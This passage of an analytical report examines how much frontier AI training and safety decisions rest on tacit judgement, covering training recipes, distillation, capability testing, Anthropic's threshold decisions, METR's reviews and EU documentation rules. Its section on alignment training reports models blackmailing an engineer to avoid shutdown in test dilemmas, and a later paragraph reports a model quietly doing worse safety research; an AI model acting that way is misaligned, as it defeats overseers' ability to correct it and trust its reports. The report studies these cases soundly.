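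Dial's main worry was "unknown unknowns", meaning problems that nobody would think to test for. His approach was to use the new chips as heavily as possible in the month before launch and to look through many plots by hand without a particular question in mind. This turned up several faults:

- In about one run in ten, roughly once every 10,000 steps, an error in a calculation that the software split across chips made the measured size of the final layer's weights collapse.
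- One setting for the embedding, the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers, looked fine at the planned learning rate. When the team raised the rate by a factor of 1.2, the largest gradient spike went from about 6 times the typical gradient to about 60 times. At a factor of 1.4 it reached about 700 times.
- In long runs the loss could blow up if the team left out a small penalty on the size of the model's raw outputs. The new optimizer held the final layer's weights at a fixed size, but another quantity feeding into that layer kept growing.

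The last fault resembles the one in Marin's 8-billion-parameter model. The team had fixed the original cause and added the fix to its recipe, but a similar problem arose from a different cause. A team that followed the recipe without watching for this might have assumed the problem was solved.

Other teams can copy part of Dial's method. A standard could require developers to test a model at somewhat more than its planned learning rate, as engineers load a bridge beyond its expected traffic. It could not specify which of the many settings to push, or how to interpret an odd-looking plot. The written recipe therefore still requires judgement, but at an earlier stage. On Marin 32B, the team had to decide what to do while the loss was spiking, whereas with the 535B model it made most of the difficult decisions before launch, when mistakes did less harm and there was time to check them.

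### Hiring the people who know

Companies pay a great deal for people who have trained frontier models. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that the company was making offers of that size only for a few leadership roles.

Large pay offers are poor evidence of tacit knowledge, because employers may have other reasons to make them. A recruit may be unusually talented, or the employer may want to weaken a competitor. A recruit may also know which of a lab's experiments failed, but that knowledge is secret rather than tacit, since it could be written down in a few pages. Engineers sometimes call what they learn on the job "tribal knowledge", a phrase that covers both the facts a team keeps to itself and the skill of knowing what to try next.

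Others think such knowledge matters little. They argue that good ideas leak or other teams rediscover them within months, and that the leading labs stay ahead because they have more chips and better software. Marin's record offers some support. Its engineers work in public, publish what they learn, and have improved very quickly. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that the base version of Snowball, the smaller of Marin's two earlier mixture-of-experts models, beats Marin 32B on the tests Marin used when it launched the 32B model. Snowball used a tenth of the computation and has a sixteenth as many active weights.

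But Marin's staff also grew from one full-time employee to ten in that year, so better recipes and more experienced people arrived at the same time. Hall wrote in his launch note that the project "barely missed a beat" while he was away from the preparations for the 535B run, first on holiday and then with a tropical fever. He says this would have been impossible a year earlier, when he was the only full-time employee. One of the engineers he credits, Mark Muchane, had joined only weeks before the launch and contributed to both the data pipeline and the training software. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer took five years to become useful. The comparison is loose, because Muchane may have brought relevant experience, but it suggests that a well-documented project can put a new person to work quickly.

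Post-training depends more on what particular companies own. Feuer, who joined Marin in 2026 to work on it, says that the public software for reinforcement learning is immature compared with what frontier labs use, and that very little good training data is public. Other new labs have bought private datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams to build their own software. These are mostly gaps in access that a lab with enough money can close, and they don't prove that the missing knowledge is hard to write down.

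### Two teams new to this scale

If the recipes are public, a team that has never trained a very large model should be able to train one. Two recent models provide a rough test of this.

Microsoft released MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion weights, of which 35 billion are active. Microsoft AI's paper *MAI-Thinking-1* describes training the model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text and code, using about 8,000 GB200 chips. Microsoft says the model competes with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests.

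Many of the parts of Microsoft's model came from other developers' publications. The pattern of attention layers follows Google's Gemma 3, the method of compressing data inside the expert layers comes from Nvidia, and the tokenizer, which splits text into short pieces, is OpenAI's. Microsoft's contribution was largely a procedure for deciding which ideas to use. It built a "ladder" of eight models, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active weights, and tested each proposed change at several sizes.

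For each change, Microsoft calculated an efficiency gain. It fitted a scaling law to the existing design, then worked out how much computation that design would need to match the loss L of the changed model:

C_existing = ((L − E)/A)^(−1/α)

The efficiency gain is C_existing divided by the computation the changed model used, so a figure above 1 favours the change. In one test, Microsoft put expert layers throughout the network, with one expert that every token shares. The gain was 1.03 counted in arithmetic operations but 0.82 measured in time, because the chips ran the new design more slowly. Microsoft kept the existing design, but a team with different chips or software could reasonably have chosen the new one.

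Microsoft also found that its comparisons of ways to share work among the experts could depend on whether its software dropped tokens, as some systems do when too many go to the same expert. Dropping even a very small number could change the conclusion. Another team might have spent months on a result that held only for its own software, much as builders of the TEA laser puzzled over a lead whose length nobody had thought to mention. Microsoft switched to a system that drops no tokens and published the warning.

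The team was experienced, however. In 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own large language models. One of the two, Mustafa Suleyman, had earlier co-founded DeepMind and now leads Microsoft AI. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore better evidence of what a company can do with public methods, experienced recruits and a great many chips than of what it could do with public methods alone.

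Arcee AI, a small American start-up, is closer to a newcomer, since it had mostly adapted other developers' models for business customers. Its Trinity Large has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee first built two smaller models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini, partly to check its data, design, recipe and infrastructure before the large run. Marin and Microsoft also worked up through smaller models, and all three have publicly described this approach.

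Trinity Large had no loss spikes, but according to the summary of a talk in AI Council's *Model Systems*, its routing began to collapse partway through the run. Routing decides which experts handle each token, and when it collapses the model uses only a few of them. Arcee's engineers made six changes at once, and the run recovered well enough to finish. Hugging Face advises changing one thing at a time, but a team whose expensive run is failing may not have time for that. The recovery alone doesn't show which of the six changes mattered, so the next team to have this problem will know only that the combination worked.

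Arcee also had help from the data company DatologyAI and the computing company Prime Intellect. Its success suggests that a small team can buy or read most of what it needs, though the mid-run rescue suggests that such a team still needs people who can improvise.

A comparison of Marin's and Microsoft's largest models shows how much the public literature has settled, and what it has left open:

| | Marin 535B-A23B | MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1 |
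|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 535 billion | 962 billion |
| Active weights | 23 billion | 35 billion |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 384 | 8 of 512 |
| Rescales queries and keys (QK-Norm) | Yes | Yes |
| Layers | 48 | 78 |
| Numbers per token in each layer (width) | 6,144 | 6,656 |
| First layer | Experts | Ordinary |
| Chips | 768 | About 8,000 |

Both teams use QK-Norm and compress data inside the expert layers by a factor of two. They disagree about how deep the network should be. Microsoft's model has 30 more layers but is only slightly wider. Both teams tested their choices carefully, so the difference probably reflects their different hardware, deadlines and aims as much as any gap in knowledge.

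### Copying a model's answers

Distillation lets a copier acquire a model's ability without learning how its developer produced it. The copier trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the copier can see the probability pᵢ that the teacher gives to each possible next token, it trains the student to minimise −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the student's own probability for that token. This penalises the student for any difference between its probabilities and the teacher's. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text of its answers, so the copier collects many answers and trains the student on them as if experts had written them.

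Either way, the copier learns nothing about the teacher's data, the failed experiments behind it or the reasons for its design. The same is true of stealing a model's weights, but distillation copies the original's abilities only in part, and the student's developer still has to know how to train a model.

Microsoft avoided distillation, which means training on the outputs of other companies' models, and lists this among its main principles. It argues that distillation gives a model abilities faster, but that a model trained by imitation lacks the steerability and robustness needed for long periods of further reinforcement learning. Microsoft also sells to businesses that care where training data comes from, so it had a commercial reason to avoid distillation whether or not its technical argument is right. If it is right, a developer that relies on distillation will find it easier to catch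 up with the leading developers than to overtake them.

Leading developers treat distillation as a threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said it was building systems to detect such campaigns, tightening its checks on accounts and sharing information with other developers. These measures make copying harder but cannot stop it entirely, because a copier's questions can look much like an ordinary customer's.

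Copying is a problem for safety standards because a rule about how the first developer trains its model doesn't bind the copier. The student model may acquire much of the teacher's ability, but the copier decides which of the teacher's refusals to reproduce.

### Measuring the lag of open models

If secret know-how mattered a great deal, models whose developers share everything would probably lag well behind the best closed ones. This gap is hard to measure because "open" has different meanings. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are open-weight, while Marin's are open-source.

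Open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind closed ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average.

Open-source projects are further back. Feuer estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, though that comparison doesn't adjust for differences in training compute or private data.

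Computing power makes these figures hard to interpret. Microsoft's efficiency gain expresses a better recipe as an equivalent increase in computation, so a team whose recipe is twice as efficient can match the test scores of a rival that uses twice the computing power. Test scores alone therefore don't show whether a lagging team lacks know-how or chips, and closed labs seldom publish how much computation they used. More chips also let a lab run more ablations, which improves its recipe, so the two advantages reinforce each other.

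Distillation also shortens the measured lag without transferring know-how, and a closed lab that delays releasing a finished model makes the lag look shorter than it is. The lag does set a rough limit on how long a lab's secrets can protect its lead, since competitors reach similar scores within months by some means. But it is only weak evidence of how much of the closed labs' practice those competitors have learned.

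### AI agents as recorders and as holders of know-how

AI agents could make training practice much more explicit. An engineer has to give an agent written instructions, and the agent's transcript records the commands it ran, the results and the changes it made. By contrast, nobody had a reason to write down the conversation when British physicists telephoned a laboratory about a laser.

Agents also give labs a more immediate reason to write down what they know. Cowan and colleagues argued that people do this when the benefits justify the effort. A manual for new employees may go unread for months, but an agent can use one the same day. Open Athena offers a tool called mumwelt for asking questions about Marin's records, which comes with "skills", or written instructions for agents on how to do a task. Someone new to the project can use it to look for the reasons behind past decisions without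 knowing whom to ask.

Models may even be able to write down rules that experts cannot state themselves. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mathematics tutoring. It used real conversations in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to work out how the experts had been thinking.

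They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and gave them different guides, or none. Each of the 456 participants in the final sample replied to five pupils' mistakes, and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' own guide narrowed the gap to 0.43 points, and the guide that GPT-4o had derived from the conversations closed it. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations was no better than the experts' own, so the improvement seems to have come from what the experts did in those conversations.

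The result is less dramatic than the paper's title, because GPT-4o's guide had a clear advantage over the experts' guide only in how caring the replies were, not in how useful they were. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and end with encouragement, while the experts' guide listed encouragement among many options. GPT-4o also scored the replies, including those that followed its own advice. In a separate test, it rated replies it had written with this guide above the experts' own, so it is unclear how far its scores reflect good teaching. Cho and colleagues got consistent results with other models as scorers, but those models may favor the same kinds of replies as GPT-4o.

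Tutoring also suits this method much better than training a frontier model does. GPT-4o had hundreds of similar cases with an expert's answer to each. A lab may deal with only a handful of serious instabilities a year, with different causes, and it seldom learns what a different choice would have led to. The method might work for more frequent decisions, such as whether an ablation's result is strong enough to act on. Labs could test the rules as Cho and colleagues did, by giving them to inexperienced people and checking whether their decisions improve.

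Agents could instead turn the know-how into something nobody can read. If an engineer asks an agent to choose a learning rate and it picks a good one, the transcript records the choice and perhaps a reason. But the choice came from a calculation over the agent's weights, and the stated reason may not be what produced it. A senior engineer's explanation can be wrong too, as the laser builders' was when they insisted on precisely machined electrodes. Colleagues, though, can argue with the engineer over several years and learn when to trust that person's judgement. Labs replace their models every few months, and a new model's judgement may differ from the old one's in ways nobody has noticed.

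Agents could also interrupt the kind of apprenticeship that weapons designers went through. If agents run ablations and repair failed jobs, junior engineers will get less practice, and a lab may eventually have few people who can tell when an agent is wrong. The American weapons laboratories had a similar problem during their pause in testing.

Still, a model's judgement is in one way easier to examine than a person's. A tester can give the model the same loss curve a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, and record what it decides, which would be impractical with a senior engineer. An outsider could therefore measure how an agent behaves in situations that matter, even if neither the agent nor its developer can explain the rule it follows. The outsider would need the exact version of the model that the lab used, along with its instructions and tools, so a lab that deletes old versions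 would lose the evidence.

Agents probably make more of a lab's practice available to a regulator, because most of what engineers used to settle in conversation could have been written down but wasn't. This helps only if labs keep the transcripts and someone can search them, since agents produce far more text than any inspector could read.

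## Which safety decisions inside a lab rest on judgement?

The know-how described so far is used to make a model capable. A developer must also find out what the finished model can do, decide whether it is safe enough to release, and train it to behave well. Much of the public evidence on this work comes from Anthropic, because it has published a good deal of its reasoning and let outsiders criticise it. Other labs face the same problems and may be handling them better or worse.

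### Testing for dangerous abilities

To elicit a model's capabilities, testers choose which version to test, how to get round its refusals, which tools to give it (such as web search), what prompts to write, how long it may reason, and how many attempts it gets. Any bad choice lowers the score, so a low score is weaker evidence of what the model can't do than a high score is of what it can do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes how the company tested Claude Mythos 5.1, gives several examples. Mythos 5.1 is a version with fewer safeguards for vetted users. It refused often enough in some of the biological tests to lower its scores, so Anthropic took several published figures from an earlier version without those safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused. Some of Anthropic's science fellows, who joined the tests for the first time, found that they needed their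 subject knowledge to phrase questions that drew out useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

Testers can also reach very different verdicts on the same model. Anthropic asks experts to rate how much a model helps them on a written scale. A 0 means it adds nothing to textbooks and a simple web search, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Two chemistry experts found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which is a 3, and a third gave it a 0. The third may have chosen a problem the model couldn't help with or questioned it badly, and the ratings aren't enough to tell which.

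Anthropic and Frontier Design Group tested how much a user's subject expertise matters by giving five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease with a model's help. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With only five teams, this is modest evidence that a good model makes up for much of what its user doesn't know. But the exercise also paired the biologists with experts in using language models, so it did not test the effect of that skill, which elicitation depends on most.

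The software that runs a test can change the result. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, to work with newer models' reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 went from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic considers these differences unimportant, which is reasonable because both models score far above the human expert average of about 0.22. Differences of this size would matter near a threshold. On a different virology task, Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81.

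Developers mostly deal with this problem by promising effort in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which dangerous abilities will trigger which safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that seven included a commitment to full elicitation, meaning an intention to test in a way that "does not underestimate the full capabilities of the model". This is the right aim, but nobody can confirm that a developer has achieved it, because the model's full ability is what the test is supposed to find out.

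Some frameworks also require labs to guess how skilled other people are. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, Amazon considers under its framework whether safeguards prevent "reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". Amazon can hire good testers, but it can only estimate how skilled the malicious actors will be.

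### When tests can no longer rule out a danger

Threshold decisions used to be easier, because a model that failed simple tasks was very unlikely to manage dangerous ones. Models now pass many of those tests, which removes the main evidence that they are safe. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since test tasks are usually simpler than the dangerous ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure".

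A developer that can't tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can act as if it has. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping people make weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. Anthropic still takes this approach to the threshold for helping someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The approach spares the company a hard judgement, but it works only if the safeguards are ready, and they may block some harmless requests.

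Anthropic does make the judgement for a higher threshold, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. It decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short but said it was somewhat uncertain, and it applied extra safeguards anyway. Its reasons included the model's lack of new ideas, its poor strategic judgement and its tendency to make mistakes only an expert would catch. No expert had rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. In June 2026 Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

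In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating AI research, a risk its policy covers. The model had already scored about as high as possible on most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

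Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought so, though five had at first answered differently. Staff contacted those five, and Anthropic wrote that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so all 16 could have believed there was a 40 per cent chance and the survey would still have looked reassuring. The survey's title and introduction told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards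 a low estimate. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR saw no sign that it had pressed them hard.

METR also doubted that employees could answer the question accurately, because its own experiments had found that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier Anthropic survey of seven researchers, none thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 could fully automate a junior researcher's work, but their estimates of how much it increased their productivity ranged from 15 to about 100 per cent.

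METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. Anthropic's staff were therefore probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for their conclusion, and the evidence from public use would not have existed before the model's release.

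### A threshold with a number in it

An obvious remedy is to replace impressions with a measurement, as Anthropic's July 2026 policy does for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions. Progress in the company's models must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI must plausibly be the cause.

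In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed this threshold. It saw no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, and did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. Two months later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the results of an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI.

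The estimate does not clearly settle the question, because it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The baseline also matters. By Cotra's account, METR compared the year to October 2026 with the year before, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. The two comparisons would give different answers if AI was already helping in the earlier year, or if progress had once been faster than it was then.

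Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR took a position between the two in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment of the company's August report. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Outsiders cannot easily choose between these views because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including evidence about the cause.

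Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which sounds inconsistent with a doubling. Cotra reconciles the figures with a simple model in which progress depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and the computing power available for experiments, K:

speed of progress ∝ L^½ × K^½

If computing power (K) stays the same, making progress s times as fast takes s² times as much labour. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be two to three times as fast to double overall progress, which implies 4 to 9 times the labour. After allowing for researchers using up the easy ideas first, Cotra arrives at about 10 times, close to the employees' figure. But this result depends heavily on the assumed exponents. If labour had an exponent of ⅔ and computing power ⅓, the same speed-up would need only about 3 to 5 times the labour. Staff's estimate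 of their own productivity can therefore support quite different conclusions about whether the company has crossed its threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's next model, describes such decisions as "a function of vibes". Anthropic again decided that it had not crossed the AI research threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. He also wrote that Anthropic's process usually gives good results, and he agreed with its decision on novel biological weapons. This is a fair assessment. The number 2 made it much clearer what people disagreed about than a survey would have, but people still had to choose the tests, the baseline and the explanation.

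Other developers rely on judgement as well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past failure rates, whereas risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numbers often come from experts. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. In METR's 2025 comparison of the frameworks, the developers xAI and Magic put much more weight on benchmark scores. Benchmarks leave less room for argument when a decision is made, but they stop being useful once models score close to the maximum, which is how Anthropic came to rely on a survey.

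### Training a model to behave well

A lab that finds a problem in testing has to train the model to behave differently, and the effects of that training are hard to predict. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of them, including Claude 4, took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this behaviour.

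The researchers traced the misbehaviour mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test had the model acting by itself with tools such as email. They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas. To their surprise, this only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22 to 15 per cent.

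The researchers then generated each response with an extra instruction telling the model to think carefully about its ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The new responses were more likely to explain why the harmful action was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude wrote a first response, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

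| Examples used in training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with responses that reason about ethics | about 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Claude advising users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also generalised better, as the model trained on it did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, even though none of the examples had Claude acting alone. Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs behaving admirably, also generalised, and cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the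 documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on close copies of the test lowered the score on that test but, unlike the other method, did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly like this, almost never resorted to blackmail, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A rule that set a maximum misbehaviour rate on a published test could therefore reward the worse method and deprive the developer of a useful warning sign.

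Results like these are hard to foresee. Training worked better when some exercises included descriptions of tools the model never needed. According to the appendix, it also worked better when an instruction to "stop at nothing" was placed before well-behaved responses, apparently because the model learned to behave well despite the instruction. A regulator listing good practices might well have banned that instruction. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand.

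In December 2026 Jack Lindsey set out the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where some methods carried over and others didn't, but it suggests that May's successes had not become a dependable technique by the end of the year.

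A process standard is useful when its steps produce much the same result wherever people follow them, as cooking poultry to a set temperature kills bacteria in any kitchen. A rule requiring developers to train models on examples of good behaviour would cover both the data that left misbehaviour at 15 per cent and the data that reduced it to about 1 per cent. The two sets of data differed in the quality of their responses, and much of that difference came from a rewriting step. Anthropic confirmed the step's importance only by removing it. A more detailed rule could require the rewrite, but Claude did the rewriting, so the result would depend on which model a developer used and how well that model understood the constitution.

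Kutasov and colleagues warn that other labs may find that details "matter in ways we haven't documented", and that other models may respond differently. They also have no systematic evidence on whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable. Nobody has published forecasts of good behaviour comparable to Marin's forecasts of loss, so a developer has to train the model and then test it, with the difficulties described above.

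### How much of this judgement developers now write down

One argument against this gloomy picture is that much has changed since 2023. The first company published a safety framework in September of that year. By March 2025 twelve companies had one, nine of them with capability thresholds, and laws in some places now require large developers to publish their frameworks. Experts who rate a model's help with weapons now use a written scale, and Anthropic has given one of its vaguest thresholds a number. Kutasov and colleagues published the steps they used to create their training data and the wording of the instructions they tried, so another lab could try to repeat their work. If several labs did so and got similar results, part of the method might become predictable enough to put into a standard.

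Developers can also write down a judgement that they cannot reduce to a rule. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's case on misaligned models as a series of numbered claims. It gives many of them a rough probability in words, such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and lists ways the company might be wrong. A critic can therefore dispute one claim without guessing at the rest of the argument. METR, for example, could criticise the staff survey in detail because Anthropic had written down the questions and shared them. The company then planned to correct its claim that no participant thought Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

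This is a strong argument for requiring developers to record the evidence, the people consulted, the reasons for a decision and any dissent. It is a weaker argument that the decisions are sound. A written reason can be wrong, and Anthropic's staff will seldom find out whether "somewhat unlikely" was a good estimate, because they can learn little about how likely a catastrophe was from the fact that it didn't happen. Detailed records also help outside reviewers only to the extent that the company lets them see and publish the evidence.

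Models now contribute to these records. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of its risk assessment, and agents do much of the research such assessments rely on. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, which limits how far anyone can trust records that models write.

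## What do current laws and standards require developers to write down?

Developers chose to publish most of the records described so far. The European Union, California and New York now require some of them by law, and six companies have made related promises to the White House. Standards bodies have also written requirements that auditors can check. These rules differ in who decides what a document must contain, who reads it, and what happens if it is wrong.

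### Annex XI of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, which it calls providers, to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists what model providers must document. Much of this is information they already have on file, such as the number of weights, the licence, the amount of computation and the energy used. They must also describe where their data came from and how they selected and cleaned it.

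One item comes much closer to covering tacit practice. Providers must describe the training process, including "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". If a lab chose a low learning rate because a senior engineer distrusted short tests, a plain reading of this clause is that the lab should write that down. But the provider decides which choices are "key", and the whole list applies only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A provider and an inspector could easily disagree about whether a one-sentence rationale is enough.

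The Act requires further documentation for models that carry systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must describe in detail how they evaluated the model, including the results, the criteria and the method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe adversarial testing and alignment training.

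Officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets, so a company cannot refuse simply because the information is valuable.

### The Code of Practice: a form with recommended lengths

Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that fills in the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while others have to show it some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

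The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a Model Documentation Form that covers the items in Annex XI. The form recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 words on "how and why key design choices were made". A provider may write more, but it has little reason to. By comparison, Meta's logbook for OPT-175B ran to 114 pages.

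The form's sample entry for the training process describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word using a common optimizer, and then trains on human preferences. That would be true of a great many models, so an inspector would learn almost nothing from it about how a particular team worked.

Access to the documentation is also limited. The AI Office receives an item only if it asks, states its legal basis and purpose, and strictly needs the item for its work. Companies that build products on a model do not receive the entries on the training process or the reasons for design choices. But providers must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could compare what a company wrote at different times.

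### The Code's safety chapter

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory must write a safety framework with risk tiers that "are measurable" and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and state its assumptions.

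Before releasing a model, the signatory must write a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must give a "detailed justification" for judging the risks acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how the company decided to go ahead. It must also include the results of the relevant evaluations and explain how testers elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers.

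The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. This is one of the chapter's best provisions, because an experienced reader who sees the prompts may be able to tell whether a low score came from the model or from clumsy testing. However, the samples show only the approaches the testers thought of.

The chapter also requires a safety margin that accounts for "under-elicitation", which is when tests understate what a model can do. The provider chooses the size of the margin, and an inspector would have trouble proving that it was too small.

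Another provision addresses a problem like the one with Fogbank, whose makers kept few records. The chapter notes that information leading up to a serious incident is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, so signatories must set up ways to record it beforehand. They must also keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk assessment. This covers safety decisions, so a team that changes the network's design partway through training would have to record its reasons under this requirement only if the change was part of managing risk.

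Many of the chapter's duties depend on open-ended terms. An "appropriate" measure can be one that meets best practice, which the glossary defines as what is "accepted amongst providers" of such models. This lets the standard rise without redrafting as the industry improves, but it also means a poor habit can pass as best practice if every lab shares it. Evaluations have to meet a higher bar, the state of the art, but most of the people who know what that is in a given month work for the labs.

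The chapter is firmer about who is responsible. It sets out separate roles for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and providing assurance, and the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis of these duties with a detailed checklist for allocating the roles. Named roles make it easier to identify who is responsible for a breach, even if the rule itself is vague.

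### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a problem. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, 3 per cent would be billions of euros.

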